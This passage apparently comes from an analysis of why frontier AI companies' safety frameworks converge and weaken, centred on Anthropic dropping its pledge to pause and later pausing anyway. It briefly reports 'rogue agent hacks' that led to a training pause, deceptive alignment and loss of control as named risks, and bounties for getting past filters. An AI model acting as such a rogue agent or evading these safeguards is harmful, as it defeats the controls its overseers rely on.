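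Harmful manipulation is a useful test of whether legal pressure explains the similarities, because the EU Code of Practice names it as a risk. If legal pressure is the explanation, companies that signed the Code should have added manipulation to their frameworks, and the others should not have. Every company fits this pattern except Amazon, which signed the Code but has not added manipulation to its published framework.

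The Code cannot be the whole reason the companies address loss of control. Google added deceptive alignment to its safety framework five months before the Commission published the Code, and Meta added loss of control to its own framework despite refusing to sign. California's law or the companies' own research could explain these additions.

The best evidence for common learning concerns autonomy. In October 2024, Anthropic decided that early signs of self-replication did not justify stronger safeguards after all, and made them a checkpoint for further tests instead. Google had dropped autonomy as a separate domain by February 2025. The two companies may have reached the same conclusion independently, but Google could also have copied Anthropic.

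#### Meta's revision in April 2026

The date of Meta's second framework fits several explanations. The framework appeared on 7 April 2026, about three months after California's Senate Bill 53 took effect and one day before Meta released Muse Spark, its first closed Muse model.

Legal pressure explains the phrases that Meta took from the California law, but not why Meta waited until April, unless its first framework already met the law's requirements. Common learning explains the timing better, because by then Meta had presumably done most of its tests on Muse Spark and could not rule out a serious biological or chemical danger. Meta's commercial plans explain the timing equally well, since a company about to launch a closed model has a reason to replace "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations".

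The content of Meta's revision is better evidence of why it was made than its date is. Meta widened the test for a dangerous model, which would not be expected if competition explained the revision, but it also gave itself more discretion to judge when safeguards were good enough. Legal pressure, learning and commercial interest may each explain a different part of the text.

#### Which promises have weakened

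Competition does not seem to have led the companies to copy the weakest promise. Amazon has had no rule for halting development since February 2025, but Microsoft and Meta kept theirs when they revised their frameworks in 2026. Meta, which had covered the fewest risk domains, also expanded its coverage from two to four.

A company can easily add a risk to its list, but a long pause could make it lose its place among the leaders. Competition may therefore weaken promises that would slow companies down, while law and imitation make the lists longer. This would explain why the frameworks cover more risks without becoming clearly stricter.

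Microsoft's framework offers some evidence of decoupling, where a company adopts a policy on paper without changing what it does. Microsoft added loss of control and manipulation to the framework after regulators had named them, but set no threshold for either. It may have added them to satisfy outsiders, or as a sincere first step on a problem nobody has solved.

Anthropic's experience, as the company describes it, is evidence against decoupling because a written rule changed what the company did. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to build better filters for requests about chemical and biological weapons. It also introduced its third level of safeguards in May 2025, although it was not sure that its models had passed the threshold that required them.

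### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

The strongest evidence for the competition account is Anthropic's decision to give up the commitment that had made its policy distinctive. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

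The more demanding safeguards, such as protecting model weights from state-backed thieves, are now mostly recommendations to the industry. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. It also promised to publish a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months, and a nonbinding "roadmap" of safety goals on which it would grade itself.

#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that the total danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet but thinks it is likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone", Futurism reported. The company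 also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost.

Other reasons came from experience with the policy. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but the results were too ambiguous. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials would provide better evidence, but more powerful models are available by the time the trials finish.

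Companies also could not put some safeguards in place on their own. RAND has said that its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, is not currently possible.

Williams and Freund also say that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. If that admission could force a company to stop, its staff are under pressure to interpret unclear results as safe. Removing the forced stop may make the company's risk reports more honest, but a report of high risk would no longer require the company to stop.

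Law and politics could have affected the timing. Senate Bill 53, which gives companies a reason to promise less, had taken effect eight weeks earlier. But Anthropic uses a separate compliance framework to meet its legal duties, so the law was probably not the main reason. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon that threatened a $200 million contract, but an unnamed source said the timing was unrelated, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

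#### The critics' reply

Many critics accept that the old policy was unworkable but object that people had relied on it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that Anthropic was right to announce the change openly, but that it still broke important promises and made future cooperation harder. He expects less careful rivals to become an excuse for almost any release. He also thinks that by accepting the logic of a race, Anthropic has made other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety.

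Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had once dismissed a critic by insisting that the policy made the conditions for a pause very clear. After the policy changed, Hubinger said he had meant only that it stated the conditions, and that he had not promised they would never change.

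Anthropic's defenders point out that the old pledge was always conditional. Williams and Freund found that the first version had an exception for an "extreme emergency". The second version widened the exception, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Sam Bowman, also of Anthropic, said the company had misjudged how policy would develop. He argued that the new commitments still matter because outsiders can verify more of what the company does.

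Even with the exception, the old policy differs from the new one in its starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if a rival moved ahead without them. Under the new one, it begins with weaker safeguards and raises them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Two companies that both followed the old rule would begin with strong safeguards, but under the new rule each could wait indefinitely for the other to act.

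Williams and Freund were at first mostly negative about Anthropic's change but came to see it more favourably, because they think openness about limits is better than a promise the company would not keep. They still worry that other companies will weaken their promises without adding the new reports. Meta's revision six weeks later kept a rule for halting development, so at least one company did not follow Anthropic on this point.

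#### What Anthropic did afterwards

Anthropic's conduct in the following months does not fit the simplest competition account, in which no company slows down alone. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company stopped some training after the summer's breaches. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company announced on 30 November that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

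Decoupling usually means that a company promises more than it does. Anthropic instead removed a promise to pause and then paused anyway. It had already clarified in April, in version 3.1 of its policy, that it might pause even where no commitment required it.

The November pause is narrower than the old pledge, which also covered training. Amodei still calls a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He presents Anthropic's voluntary actions as first steps towards the legislation he wants, so they are also a form of lobbying. Mowshowitz promised in April to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Whether the November pause qualifies depends on how long it lasts and what Anthropic builds in the meantime.

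There is also some evidence that Anthropic follows its new text. Its bug bounty programme rewards outsiders for finding ways past its filters, and one roadmap goal was to develop an internal method that worked at least as well as all the participants' efforts combined. Anthropic, which chose the goal and judged the result itself, reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early.

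### Which explanations can be told apart

Official pressure explains the timing of the February 2025 cluster of frameworks much better than common learning does. The first frameworks came too early for any law to explain them. Legal pressure accounts for several later additions, but signing a code does not always change a company's published text, as Amazon's case shows.

Imitation and professional norms are much harder to tell apart. A shared phrase could have come from a competitor's framework or from METR's summaries and template. Dated drafts would show which source a company's staff were working from.

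Competition and learning both influenced Anthropic's decision, but its policy suggests that rivals' behaviour was a large part of the reason. Anthropic promises to delay its most capable models until its safeguards match its competitors', if all the competitors with such models can make a strong case for safety. If the company had learned only that pausing was a bad idea, it would have no reason to restore the commitment to pause when its rivals became safer.

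Other companies reason in similar ways. Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI takes other developers' behaviour into account when it judges risk. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators. Anthropic's November pause is a partial counterexample.

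Decoupling is the hardest explanation to test because outsiders cannot see how often a framework changed a decision that managers had already made. Legal pressure would be easier to test, because researchers could compare companies just above and just below the revenue threshold in Senate Bill 53. If only those above it added the required parts, the law would be the likely cause.

### If laws weaken or one company takes the lead

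| Explanation | If laws weaken | If one company takes a clear lead |
|---|---|---|
| Legal pressure | Companies drop the parts that only the law requires | Little changes, because the same duties still apply |
| Imitation | Texts stay similar until a prominent company changes its own | Others copy the leader, whether its rules are strict or weak |
| Professional norms | Practices survive while the same specialists remain in charge | The leader's staff carry its methods to other companies |
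| Decoupling | The texts survive if customers and the public still expect them | The leader's published text reveals little about its conduct |
| Competition | Promises weaken faster, because the legal minimum has gone | The leader can afford to slow down, but those behind it cannot |
| Common learning | Companies keep the safeguards their tests support | The leader's rules change first, and others follow when their models catch up |

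A new federal act could weaken regulation by replacing strict state rules with a lower national standard. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing. If the stricter state duties disappeared and the frameworks stayed the same for several years, legal pressure would look less important than it does now.

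A clear lead would test whether competition is what prevents companies from pausing. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment if it is about to build a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It would wait until it could make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. If the safeguards took eight months to build and the lead lasted five, the promise would expire before the safeguards were ready.

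The promise is also hard to trigger. "Highly capable" means roughly that a model could replace or dramatically speed up large teams of top researchers. Competitors may keep their best models secret, so a company that needs clear evidence of its lead could be well ahead and still conclude that it has to keep racing.
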